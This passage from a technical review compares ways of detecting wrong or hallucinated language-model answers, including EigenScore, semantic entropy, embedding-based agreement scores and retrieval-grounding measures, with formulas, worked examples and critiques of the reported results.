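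These examples suggest that clipping makes the model's answers more varied, whether they are right or wrong. Clipping can still raise the AUROC if wrong answers become more varied than right ones, but the small gains suggest that the difference is slight.

### Mathematics

Wang and colleagues used EigenScore as a baseline when they evaluated Chain-of-Embedding. Its average AUROC over seven models was 0.479 on mathematics, 0.519 on reasoning, 0.525 on general knowledge and 0.593 on reading comprehension. On mathematics, the scores for individual models ranged from 0.356 in Qwen1.5-7B to 0.626 in Qwen2-7B, and four of the seven were below 0.5.

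The models wrote out their working on these problems, so two samples could reach the same answer in different words or by different methods. That can't fully explain the result, because such differences also affect a score based on word overlap, which averaged 0.654 on mathematics. The samples for that score came from adding small random changes to the question. Agreement between samples still contained useful information that EigenScore did not capture.

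Wang and colleagues suggest that embeddings often represent mathematics inaccurately, citing an earlier paper of theirs, *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, they plotted embeddings of questions and answers from different areas of mathematics. The answers crowded together even when the questions had little in common. The researchers call this "pattern collapse" and attribute it to mathematical answers consisting largely of the same ten digits and a few symbols. In translation, outputs from different subject areas stayed apart.

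The explanation is plausible but incomplete. That paper compared answers to different questions to detect problems unlike the ones a model had trained on, whereas EigenScore compares several answers to the same question. If right and wrong answers crowd together, the AUROC should be close to 0.5. But it was 0.356 for Qwen1.5-7B, which means the samples usually had a higher EigenScore when the model was right.

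Vector length might cause such a reversal. Shorter vectors lower EigenScore, so the shorter middle-layer states that Wang and colleagues saw in wrong answers would make the model look more confident. However, they showed this pattern in Qwen2-7B, the model in which EigenScore did best on mathematics, and they used averaged states. Recomputing EigenScore with every vector scaled to length 1 would test the idea directly.

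### Does step-by-step reasoning hide disagreement?

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes wrong answers harder to detect. Four models, three chain-of-thought prompts, four datasets and two ways of judging correctness gave 96 comparisons per detection method. None of the datasets was about mathematics.

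EigenScore's AUROC fell in 48 of its 96 comparisons (50%), while across all eight methods it fell in 440 of 768 (57%). Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods based on agreement between samples are more robust to chain-of-thought prompting than methods in which the model judges its own answer.

In one example, a model gave the wrong answer when asked for Walter Matthau's first film. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it added that its answer came from reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. But 3 of the 15 answers sampled for EigenScore named the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, so there was still some disagreement to detect.

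Rises and falls were evenly split, but some of the changes the prompts caused were large. In Llama 3.1 70B, when the researchers judged answers by meaning, the simplest chain-of-thought prompt raised EigenScore's AUROC from 0.658 to 0.802 on PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, the same prompt lowered it from 0.654 to 0.551 on HaluEval, another question set.

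Whether EigenScore rises or falls seems to depend on the model. On the three question-answering datasets, it fell in only 3 of 18 comparisons with Mistral 7B, but in at least 13 of 18 with the DeepSeek model. This might be because the DeepSeek model was trained to reason, but one reasoning model isn't enough to tell.

Part of the change may also come from a different set of errors, since chain-of-thought prompts usually made the models more accurate. If the prompts mainly correct mistakes that vary from sample to sample, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones the model repeats every time, which EigenScore cannot detect.

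## What changes when sampled answers are compared by a separate embedding model?

A separate embedding model can measure how closely sampled answers agree without access to the language model that generated them. On short factual questions, these agreement scores predict correctness about as well as semantic entropy, and sometimes slightly better. They seem to do worse when the answers are numbers, and they are still high when the language model repeats the same mistake in every sample.

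### One minus the average cosine

Semantic embedding uncertainty (SEU) is the simplest of these scores. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, sample M answers to a question, convert each into a vector e with Sentence-BERT, and subtract the average pairwise cosine from 1:

$$\text{SEU} = 1 - \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

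Suppose three answers have pairwise cosines of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.60. The average is 0.75, so the SEU is 0.25. Cosines of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 have the same average, but no three vectors can have these pairwise cosines. The first two correspond to angles of about 18 and 26 degrees, so the third angle can be at most about 44 degrees, while a cosine of 0.40 requires an angle of about 66 degrees.

Grewal and colleagues tested SEU on three small open models and three sets of short factual questions, with five sampled answers per question. In all nine combinations of model and question set, SEU's AUROC matched or exceeded those of semantic entropy and two scores based on token probabilities.

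Like EigenScore, SEU fails when a model repeats the same mistake. When asked when the first *Hunger Games* book came out, Phi-3.5-mini answered "2009" five times, so its SEU was 0. Mistral 7B gave the correct year, 2008, in all five samples, but only four of them added the book's title in brackets. That difference in wording raised its SEU above 0, so the correct answer was scored as less certain than the wrong one.

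### The two-way entailment test

Semantic entropy, the main rival to SEU, sorts the answers into groups before measuring how much they vary:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Give pairs of answers to a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Put two answers in the same group only if each follows from the other.
3. Add up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in each group, and scale the totals so that they sum to 1.
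4. Compute the entropy of the group probabilities p:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, a discrete version of the entropy uses each group's share of the answers instead. If seven of ten answers are KRAS G12C and three are G12D, the discrete entropy is 0.61, compared with 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ.

Grewal and colleagues object that the test in step 2 is too strict. In one of their examples, the classifier put "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" and "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body" in separate groups. They attribute this to the extra detail "in the body", but the two answers had a cosine of 0.974. If the classifier separated five answers because of small differences like this, the discrete entropy would be 1.61, the maximum for five answers. If every pair of those answers had a cosine of 0.974,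 SEU would be only 0.026.

*Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multi-Dimensional Responses* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case. One answer to a question about how many students became heroes said that "these three" did, and another listed the three names. The entailment probability, averaged over both directions, was 0.015. The paper does not report the cosine similarity of the two answers' embeddings, so it is unclear whether an embedding model would have done better.

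The entailment test also compares each pair of answers separately, so it can match answer A with both B and C but fail to match B with C. Embeddings limit this inconsistency because two vectors that are both very close to a third must be fairly close to each other.

However, both answers are correct in all three of Grewal and colleagues' example pairs. A high cosine for two correct answers is useful only if contradictory answers have a lower one. If the cosine between a G12C answer and a G12D answer were 0.95, a sample with seven of one and three of the other would have an SEU of 0.023, slightly lower than that of the mitochondria paraphrases. A criterion strict enough to separate harmless paraphrases can also separate these two mutations.

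Using either score to accept or reject answers requires a threshold. Grewal and colleagues chose the one that maximised the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. (Conformal methods choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee.) On NQ Open, a version of Natural Questions without supporting passages, the results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Score | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
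|---|---|---|
| SEU | 77.7% | 26.1% |
| Semantic entropy | 65.4% | 16.6% |

Semantic entropy accepts fewer right answers than SEU, and Grewal and colleagues see this as evidence that it overestimates uncertainty. But a stricter threshold would make any score accept fewer right answers. If 500 of 1,000 answers are right, SEU accepts 388 right answers and 130 wrong ones, while semantic entropy accepts 327 and 83. So 75% of the answers SEU accepts are right, compared with 80% for semantic entropy. SEU does have a larger gap between the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong ones, at 52 percentage points against 49. Its advantage was bigger with Mistral 7B, at 41 points against 33.

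### What do later measures add to the average?

An average can hide how the answers are arranged, so several later methods replace it with more complex formulas. The differences between these formulas matter less than one might expect.

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, generalise semantic entropy so that it needs no groups. For each answer, they divide its similarity f to every answer, including itself, by a constant τ, take the exponentials, add them up and take the logarithm. The score, SNNE, is the average of these logarithms with the sign reversed:

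$$\text{SNNE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{f(a_i, a_j)/\tau}$$

The exponentials give more weight to each answer's closest neighbours, so one odd answer has less influence than it would in a plain average. If all pairs within a group have the same fixed similarity and pairs from different groups add nothing, the formula becomes discrete semantic entropy. If τ is very large, the formula ranks questions almost exactly as the average similarity would. For f, the main experiments used ROUGE-L rather than a cosine. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

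Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, treat the answers as points in a network. For embeddings of length 1, the link between two answers with cosine c has the weight

$$w = e^{-(1-c)/\sigma^2}$$

With σ = 0.1, a cosine of 0.99 gives a weight of 0.37, but a cosine of 0.95 gives 0.007. EGKE then calculates how heat placed on each answer would spread along the links in a fixed time and puts the results in a matrix. It scales the matrix's eigenvalues to sum to 1 and calculates their entropy. For ten answers, the entropy is 1.30 if they are all identical and close to 2.30 if none are similar enough to be linked.

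*Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is one of two other methods that measure a volume. It uses nearly the same formula as EigenScore, but with sentence embeddings instead of hidden states. It scales the embeddings of 20 answers to length 1, projects them onto the directions with the most variance, and takes the log-determinant of the matrix of their dot products. The result is the logarithm of the squared volume of a slanted box with the projected vectors as its edges. Scaling to length 1 removes the effect of vector length that complicates EigenScore.

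Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, instead look for 16 corner points whose mixtures reproduce every answer's embedding as closely as possible. Each corner is itself a mixture of the answers' embeddings. Their score, Geometric Volume, is the logarithm of the volume the corners enclose, divided by the number of dimensions.

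The table compares each measure's AUROC with those of semantic entropy and an average similarity. For SNNE and EGKE, the last column uses the setting at which the measure is closest to an average.

| Measure | Tested on | Measure | Semantic entropy | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Volume | TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.797 | 0.739 | 0.733 |
| Semantic Volume | TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.797 | 0.732 | 0.787 |
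| SNNE | Five datasets, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.832 | 0.79 | 0.830 |
| Geometric Volume | TriviaQA, average of four models | 0.777 | 0.780 | Not tested |
| EGKE | Five datasets, average of six models | 0.793 | 0.792 | 0.750 |

Semantic Volume's lead over the average-similarity baseline shrank from 0.064 to 0.010 when a larger model answered the questions. Li and colleagues do not specify whether this baseline averaged cosines or word overlap, so Semantic Volume's gain over mean cosine is uncertain.

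SNNE's lead over an average of the same similarities is only 0.002. A separate baseline from Nguyen and colleagues, which averages ROUGE-L scores, had an AUROC of 0.79. With τ = 100, SNNE should rank questions almost identically to that baseline, yet it scored 0.830. Most of its apparent advantage over this baseline therefore probably comes from a difference in implementation, not from the formula.

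EGKE gained more from a narrower σ. At σ = 0.7, the widest setting tested, the weight of a link is nearly linear in the cosine, so the entropy depends mainly on the average cosine. Narrowing σ to 0.1 raised the average AUROC by about 0.04 and helped in all six models.

A likely reason for the difference is that ROUGE-L is already 0 for two different one-word answers, while their cosine similarity may still be high. A narrow σ discounts this partial similarity. With an even narrower σ, only exact repeats would eventually count, and 0.1 was the lowest value tested, so much of EGKE's success on short answers may come from detecting near-identical strings.

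Like EigenScore, Semantic Volume is very sensitive to repeated answers. It is −1.7 before the projection for two answers with a cosine of 0.9, but about −22 for two identical answers, because only a constant of 10⁻¹⁰ keeps the determinant above zero. Li and colleagues report that exact repeats are rare, but in one of their examples, a confident model answers "Spain" in all five of the samples shown.

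Geometric Volume had a higher AUROC than Semantic Volume in 15 of 16 tests on wrong answers and tied in the other. Its AUROC was higher than semantic entropy's in 10 tests and lower in 6. A plausible advantage of Geometric Volume is that it depends only on the differences between embeddings, so any component that all the answers share cancels out. Phillips and colleagues instead argue that it is more precise because a box with the same edges has a volume m! times larger, where m is the number of dimensions. This explanation is less plausible because, if m is the same for every question, the factor adds a constant to the logarithm and cannot change the ranking.

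### Picking the best of the samples

These scores all apply to the question as a whole. To score individual answers, Phillips and colleagues combine an answer's distance from its five nearest neighbours, its distance from the average embedding, and how much it depends on corner points that few other answers use. They then replace the model's default answer with the sample that stands out least.

On medical questions for which the samples included both right and wrong answers, this lowered the error rate by 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model. On TriviaQA, the change ranged from a 6.9-point reduction to a 0.5-point increase.

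Whether comparing embeddings helps depends on how many of the sampled answers are wrong. When at most half were wrong, the wrong answers tended to lie further from the average and from their neighbours. When more than three quarters were wrong, the right answers were the outliers instead, so a method that prefers the most typical answer will tend to choose a wrong one.

### Answers that differ by one name, number or date

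In one of Phillips and colleagues' examples, the correct answer was "Indonesia", and the samples also included "Brazil", "Pakistan" and "not specified". The two wrong countries were closer to "Indonesia" than "not specified" was, presumably because the embeddings reflected the kind of answer as well as its content. Naming the wrong country would therefore look like a smaller disagreement than declining to name one.

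The EGKE experiments included SVAMP, a dataset of elementary arithmetic word problems with numerical answers. EGKE did worse than semantic entropy on SVAMP in all six models, with an average AUROC of 0.802 against 0.827. On the other four datasets it did slightly better, at 0.791 against 0.783. Most of the SVAMP gaps for individual models are within the margin of error, but their consistent direction suggests that the encoder separates numbers less reliably than the entailment classifier does.

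Common ways of marking answers can hide this weakness. If the correct date is 14 September 2008 and the model answers 14 September 2009, two of the three words match, so ROUGE-L is 0.67. Grewal and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and, on TriviaQA, Phillips and colleagues all treat a score above 0.3 as correct. They would therefore mark the wrong date as correct, and an uncertainty score would not be penalized for missing the difference. Good results on these benchmarks are thus weak evidence that an encoder can tell such answers apart.

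### Does it help to add the question?

An answer such as "2008" means little without its question, so Sankalpana and colleagues put the question before each answer in the encoder's input. This could help the encoder interpret a name or number, but they did not test the method without the question.

Adding the question also gives all of its answers a lot of text in common. If distinct tokens again had perpendicular vectors of equal length, mean pooling would give two different one-word answers a cosine of 0. Putting a 15-token question in front of both would raise it to 0.94, and a 30-token question would raise it to 0.97. A real encoder can learn to give the answer more weight, but some of this effect may remain. AUROC compares answers to different questions, so answers could look more certain just because their questions are longer. The high cosines may also partly explain why EGKE works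 best with a small σ.

Other preprocessing can remove differences in meaning. EGKE converts answers to lower case and deletes punctuation, which correctly merges "September 14, 2008" with the same date followed by a period, but would also turn 1.5 into 15.

A more ambitious option is to have another language model rewrite each answer as a set of standalone factual claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues did this for the entailment comparison, and the average similarity between answers on NQ Open rose from 0.18 to 0.33. The increase is an improvement if it comes from matching paraphrases, but the average does not show whether contradictory answers also became more similar. The rewriting model could also add mistakes.

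### Longer answers

Longer answers affect the two approaches in opposite ways. They contain more details that can differ, so an entailment test tends to split them into more groups. When Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, the rank correlation between average answer length and the number of groups was 0.83. Discrete semantic entropy is at its maximum when every answer is in its own group, so it cannot distinguish between questions where this happens.

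Embeddings can make long answers look too similar, because mean pooling can obscure one wrong name among the words the answers share. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector may not be able to represent a long, complex answer.

Even so, Geometric Volume did fairly well on K-QA, a set of 201 real patients' questions that call for long answers. Its AUROC averaged 0.695 over four models, compared with 0.648 for semantic entropy. Most of that difference came from GPT-4o mini, for which semantic entropy did no better than chance. GPT-4o judged the answers against references written by physicians, which avoids the problems of ROUGE-L but introduces GPT-4o's own errors.

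### Does a better encoder help?

A larger encoder doesn't necessarily improve the score. When Li and colleagues replaced their 1.5-billion-parameter encoder with two much larger ones, accuracy stayed at about 58%. However, the task was to detect ambiguous questions using rewritten versions of them, not to detect wrong answers. Half of the questions were ambiguous, so guessing would score 50%. Since every encoder did poorly, the result is weak evidence about whether the choice of encoder matters.

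An encoder's high ranking on general embedding tasks doesn't guarantee a good confidence signal either. Nguyen and colleagues compared SNNE using ROUGE-L with SNNE using cosines from an encoder that had ranked first on a leading embedding benchmark. They measured how well each version ranked outputs by quality, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On summaries written by Phi-3-mini, the cosine version scored 0.56 and the ROUGE-L version 0.64. On translations, both scored 0.75. They measured quality with BERTScore, so the ROUGE-L version's higher score on summaries was not simply a result of using the same formula to judge quality.

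There is little evidence so far that specialised subjects need a specialised encoder. Sankalpana and colleagues warn that their general-purpose encoder might miss distinctions in biomedicine, but on biomedical questions EGKE's average AUROC was 0.860, almost the same as semantic entropy's 0.862.

Changing the encoder changes the scale of the score. If sampled answers were as unrelated as Parupudi's random pairs of texts, their SEU would be about 0.30 with E5-large and 0.98 with all-mpnet-base. A threshold of 0.4 might work with all-mpnet-base but accept almost every answer with E5-large. Likewise, a value of EGKE's σ that separates answers well with one encoder may link all of them, or none, with another.

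## Can one answer be scored against its question, its source or known answers?

Cosine similarity can compare a single answer with its question, with a document in the prompt, or with answers already marked right or wrong. Similarity to the question mostly shows that the answer is on topic, and similarity to a document can show that the answer stays close to it. Similarity to known answers is better evidence of truth, but known answers are rarely available when a confidence score is needed.

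### Relevance, faithfulness and truth

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Saudi Arabia?" twice, once wrongly with "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah" and once correctly with "Riyadh". The question and the wrong answer share six of their seven words, so if distinct words again have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the averages of their word vectors have a cosine of 6/7, or 0.86. The right answer shares no words with the question, so its cosine is 0. If it were also a full sentence, both answers would score 0.86. A real encoder would place "Riyadh" closer to the question, but repeating the question's words would still raise the longer answer's score.

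The Jeddah answer is relevant but false. If a document in the prompt wrongly named Jeddah as the capital, the answer would also be faithful, meaning that its source supports it. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) give an example of an answer that may be true but is not faithful. A model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which is not in the source. They call an unsupported addition like this an extrinsic hallucination, and a contradiction of the source, such as naming Charles Dickens as the author, an intrinsic hallucination.

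Cosine similarity can rank these two errors in the wrong order. With the same simple word vectors, the source "Austen wrote Pride and Prejudice" has a cosine of 0.80 with "Dickens wrote Pride and Prejudice", but only 0.67 with "Austen, who completed the manuscript in 1797, wrote Pride and Prejudice".

### Does the answer draw on the retrieved document?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The model may still contradict them or add claims that they don't support. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, detect this partly with an internal cosine, the external context score. It relies on attention heads, the parts of a layer that give each earlier token a weight and pass on information from the tokens with high weights. For one head, the score works as follows:

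1. For each token in the response, select the 10% of document tokens to which the head gives the most weight.
2. Average the last-layer hidden states of the selected tokens.
3. Take the cosine between that average and the response token's own last-layer state.
4. Average the cosines over all the tokens in the response.

$$E = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t \in r}\cos\left(e_t,\ h_t^{(L)}\right), \qquad e_t = \frac{1}{|I_t|}\sum_{j \in I_t} h_j^{(L)}$$

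Here r is the response, I_t is the set of selected document tokens and L is the last layer. For a 300-token document, each e is the average of 30 states.

Sun and colleagues tested the score on RAGTruth, a dataset of responses that annotators had checked against the source documents. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average score on responses without hallucinations. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because every head uses the same last-layer states and they differ only in which document tokens they select.

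A low score could mean that the head attended to the wrong passage, or that the model attended to the right one but lost the information later. To find out which, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge, for hallucinated responses, whether the most-attended passage was enough to reveal the conflict. It was enough in 77.5% of cases, so the model had usually attended to the right passage.

They also built a version that uses an external encoder. This version splits the document and the response into chunks, pairs the chunks using the model's attention, and takes the cosine between the BGE sentence embeddings in each pair. The table gives the AUROC of each context score on its own, for RAGTruth and for Dolly, a second set of tasks with accurate documents.

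| Model | RAGTruth, hidden states | RAGTruth, embeddings | Dolly, hidden states | Dolly, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.723 | 0.710 | 0.663 | 0.755 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.804 | 0.723 | 0.686 | 0.738 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.734 | 0.692 | 0.611 | 0.617 |

Hidden states did better on RAGTruth and embeddings did better on Dolly. The encoder may not be the cause, because one version compares tokens and the other compares chunks. EigenScore, which ignores the document, scored only 0.605 to 0.664 on RAGTruth, but it scored 0.661 to 0.721 on Dolly and beat the hidden-state version there in all three models.

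The complete ReDeEP detector subtracts the context score from a parametric knowledge score, which measures how much the feed-forward parts of the later layers change the predicted probabilities. These parts store much of what the model learned in training. Adding the parametric knowledge score raised all twelve figures in the table, by 0.009 to 0.119. The detector needs some labelled responses, because Sun and colleagues used them to choose how many heads and layers to include.

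### What if the document is wrong?

Sun and colleagues assume that the retrieved documents are accurate, so their results concern faithfulness to those documents. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *LLM Microscope*. For each TriviaQA question, they prepared three documents: one containing the right answer, a copy in which a language model had replaced that answer with a wrong one, and an unrelated one from another question. Llama 3 8B answered 70.8% of questions correctly with no document, 88.8% with the correct document, 35.8% with the incorrect one and 57.9% with the unrelated one.

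They then rescaled the parametric knowledge score to have the same average as the context score, and subtracted it from the context score. The table shows how often this combined score was higher with the correct document than with the alternative (guessing would give 50%).

| Model | Correct above incorrect | Correct above irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85.5% | 86.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.2% | 90.5% |
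| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.9% | 70.6% |

When Liu and colleagues instead prompted the models to output a confidence score, the score was higher with the correct document than with the incorrect one in only about 20% of cases. Ties counted as failures, so the two scores may often have been equal.

The results are for the combined score, so they don't show how much of the success comes from the cosine. They also compare two documents for the same question, whereas a user normally has one document and needs to know whether its score is high enough.

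It is also unclear what the combined score detects. Unlike a correct document, an altered one usually conflicts with what the model learned in training. If the score detects that conflict, it would miss a false document that repeats a misconception the model has learned. The altered documents may also have contained clumsy or inconsistent passages that affected the score.

### Comparing a translation with the original

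Translation is well suited to comparing an output with its source, because a translation should contain everything in the original and nothing else. A multilingual encoder trained to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors allows a direct comparison. A low cosine suggests that the translation's meaning differs from the original's, but the cosine may stay high even when the translation drops a "not" or changes a number.

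Alansari and Luqman warn that fluent translations with the wrong meaning are a particular risk in languages with little training data. They also report that embedding-based detection can get worse in these languages, so it may be least reliable where errors are most likely.

### Scoring the steps of the reasoning

Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, compare each step of a model's written reasoning with its input, which can include text, images, sound and video. Another model splits the reasoning into steps, and a separate encoder turns all four kinds of data into vectors in the same space. The researchers then rescale every cosine c to (1 + c)/2 and compute several scores.

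Grounding is the highest similarity between a step and any image, audio clip or video in the prompt, averaged over the steps:

$$G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{v} S(r_i, v)$$

Here m is the number of steps, r_i is a step, v is one of the inputs and S is the rescaled cosine. The inputs exclude the question's text, so a step cannot score well just by repeating the question, as the Jeddah answer did.

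Three other scores measure coherence. Smoothness is the average similarity between each step and the next, and density is the average similarity over all pairs of steps. Convergence combines how close the steps are to the final answer with whether the later steps are closer than the earlier ones. None of these scores measures whether the premises are true, so a smooth argument from a false premise can score well. Reasoning with only one step gets the maximum smoothness and density by default, even if that step is a bare assertion.

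Ghinassi and colleagues had two models answer each question six times, then used the scores to weight the votes for each answer. The confidence score is the majority answer's share of the total weight. If four answers agree and have a weight of 0.6 each, while the other two have a weight of 0.7 each, the confidence score is 2.4/3.8, or 0.63, compared with 0.67 without weights. They tested this method on the 3,730 questions in UNO-Bench, which has four subsets: one with only sound, one with only images and video, and two that combine sound with vision. The table gives the average AUROC over the four subsets.

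| Confidence score | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted share of votes | 0.593 | 0.656 |
| Weighted by grounding | 0.610 | 0.659 |
| Weighted by smoothness | 0.609 | 0.656 |

The gains are small and uneven. On open-ended questions that combine sound and vision, smoothness raised Gemini's AUROC from 0.633 to 0.688 but lowered MiniCPM's from 0.678 to 0.653.

Most of the signal comes from the votes. When Ghinassi and colleagues compared only questions with the same unweighted vote share, average AUROC for Gemini fell to 0.533 for both grounding and smoothness. For MiniCPM, it was 0.528 for grounding and 0.539 for smoothness.

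They also tested whether grounding depends on the actual images and sounds. Using a version that compares the whole answer with the input, they replaced each question's media with media from another question of the same type. The true media gave a higher AUROC than the replacements for both models on all four subsets, by an average of 0.027. Grounding therefore contains information about the input, but it predicted correctness only weakly, with an average AUROC between 0.517 and 0.541.

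Weighting the votes discards most of that information. If a question's media raise the weights of all six answers by 10%, each answer's share of the total weight stays the same. With the weighted vote, the advantage of the true media shrank to between 0.003 and 0.007.

### Comparing with answers already marked right or wrong

Goloviznina and Kotelnikov (2024), in *I've got the "Answer"! Interpretation of LLMs Hidden States in Question Answering*, compared each answer's hidden states with those of answers known to be true or false. They used 200 questions about Russian texts, each with five true and five false answers. Annotators wrote some of the answers, and GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased these to produce the rest. They gave each of three 7B models the text, the question and one answer at a time, and recorded the last token's state at every layer. They then computed each answer's average cosine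 similarity to the true answers and to the false answers, and averaged over the layers.

| Comparison | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers with the true group | 0.824 | 0.846 | 0.800 |
| False answers with the false group | 0.779 | 0.808 | 0.752 |
| Answers with the opposite group | 0.734 | 0.767 | 0.701 |

Goloviznina and Kotelnikov conclude that true and false answers occupy different parts of the hidden-state space. But paraphrasing could explain much of this separation, because answers that say the same thing should have similar states whether or not they are true. In their printed example, all five true answers say that a man wants to keep a relationship secret, and four of the five false ones say that servants reported a death.

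The averages within each group may also be too high. The paper defines an answer's similarity to a group as its average cosine with all the answers in that group. Taken literally, this includes the answer's cosine with itself, which is always 1. Without that comparison, Llama's averages within each group would fall to 0.780 for true answers and 0.724 for false ones, and the false answers would be slightly less similar to one another than to the true answers.

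Even without these problems, the measure would be a diagnostic rather than a confidence score. It can help locate the layers where true and false answers differ most, which were usually layers 12 to 16. But scoring an answer to a new question requires known true and false answers to that question, and anyone who has those can check the new answer directly. A trained probe needs labelled answers only to other questions.

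Comparing external embeddings with a reference has the same limitation. *CheckEmbed* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2024) turns each whole answer into one sentence embedding, then compares the answers with one another and, if available, with a reference. In one test, GPT-4o extracted definitions from legal documents ten times, and the researchers compared its replies with an expert's list. The replies were consistent and close to the expert's list for one document, but inconsistent and further from the list for another. Two selected documents cannot show how often consistent replies are wrong.

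CheckEmbed was good at recognising topics. Its scores for passages about the same thing in different styles barely overlapped with its scores for passages about different things in the same style. Small errors were harder to detect. When GPT-4o put between one and ten deliberate errors into legal summaries, the scores were clearly lower only with more than five. In scientific descriptions, a single error clearly lowered the scores, but GPT-4o wrote the faulty passages from scratch, so they may have differed from the correct ones in other ways.

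CheckEmbed's benchmark results are based on agreement between sampled answers, even on RAGTruth, which includes source documents. In RAGTruth's task of turning structured data into text, the method put all 900 responses in the same class with four of its six encoders, although only some of the responses contained hallucinations.

### Using labels to train the comparison

*The Geometry of Truth* (Mir, 2025) introduces Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics, which compares GPT-2's hidden states with embeddings from a separate encoder, MiniLM. At each layer, the method averages GPT-2's token states and passes the average through a small trained network. A second network converts a MiniLM sentence embedding into a vector of the same size, and the method computes the cosine s between the two networks' outputs.

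Training pushes s towards 1 for texts labelled factual and below −δ for texts labelled hallucinated, where δ is a small margin. The losses are:

$$\ell_{\text{factual}} = (1-s)^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{hallucinated}} = \max(0,\ s+\delta)^2$$

Every training text therefore needs a label. Mir used answers from TruthfulQA and artificial pairs, such as one statement that the French Revolution began in 1789 and another that it began in 1812.

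Mir calls the MiniLM vector the "ground-truth embedding" but formally defines it as an embedding of the generated text. Under that definition, both vectors in the cosine represent the same text, and a high value means only that the text resembles those labelled factual in training. If the encoder receives a reference answer instead, the method needs the correct answer to every new question.

The average cosine at the last layer was 0.855 for factual texts and −0.285 for hallucinated ones, and a classifier trained on the method's measurements had an AUROC of 0.959. These results may be too optimistic, because Mir reports the classifier's performance on a dataset of 1,000 texts, including 800 used for training. Mir also reports a balanced accuracy of only about 0.73 alongside the validation loss. One plot shows average cosines of about −0.15 for factual texts and −0.20 for hallucinated ones.

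The average distance between successive layers' converted states was 0.263 for both kinds of text, so the separation came from the trained comparison with MiniLM rather than from how far the states moved between layers.

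## Do internal and external similarities capture the same thing?

Internal and external similarities only partly capture the same thing. Both rise when a model keeps giving the same answer and fall when its answers vary, so they often lead to the same conclusion. When they disagree, neither is reliably right. The experiments that compare them change the formula as well as the vectors, so it is hard to tell how much using internal states helps.

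### What the vectors can contain

A hidden state can draw on everything before it, so if a model answers "2008", the state at the last token can encode both the question and how close the model came to writing "2009" instead. An external encoder that receives only "2008" has neither piece of information. Adding the question to its input doesn't tell it how likely "2009" was, because the text records only the chosen token, not the probabilities of the others. Sampling several answers recovers some of that information. If seven of ten samples are "2008" and three are "2009", the texts alone show that the model was split between the two answers.

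Chen and colleagues argue for hidden states on the grounds that turning them into words loses information, but anyone who has the model's weights can recover the states from the prompt and answer. The choice of each token is the only random step in writing an answer, so running the prompt and answer through the model again produces the same hidden states, apart from rounding. The operator of an open model could therefore compute an internal score months later from a log of prompts and answers, but a customer of a closed model could not, because they don't have the weights.

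The external encoder also has separate weights and training, and that training usually teaches it to place differently worded texts with the same meaning close together. The language model's plain hidden states are not organized this way, as the poor match between Llama 2's last-token states and human similarity ratings showed. But the encoder learned similarity from other texts for other purposes, so it may place two answers close together that the language model treats as competing alternatives.

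### Four combinations

Chen and colleagues report internal and external scores for the same sampled answers from LLaMA-7B on 11 example questions. The internal score is EigenScore, the log-determinant measure of how widely the samples' hidden states spread. The external score comes from SelfCheckGPT, which compares the model's answer with its samples, here using BERTScore. Both scores are low when the answers are similar. Scores count as confident below −1.74 for EigenScore and below 0.168 for the external score.

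| Internal similarity | External similarity | Two of the answers | EigenScore | External score | Was the model right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | "electors" and "electors" | −2.63 | 0.00 | Yes |
| High | Low | "britain" and "england" | −2.23 | 0.397 | Yes |
| Low | High | "start in ottawa and end in toronto" and "it starts in toronto and ends in ottawa" | −1.05 | 0.149 | No |
| Low | Low | "the alchemyst" and "the magician's nephew" | −1.41 | 0.431 | No |

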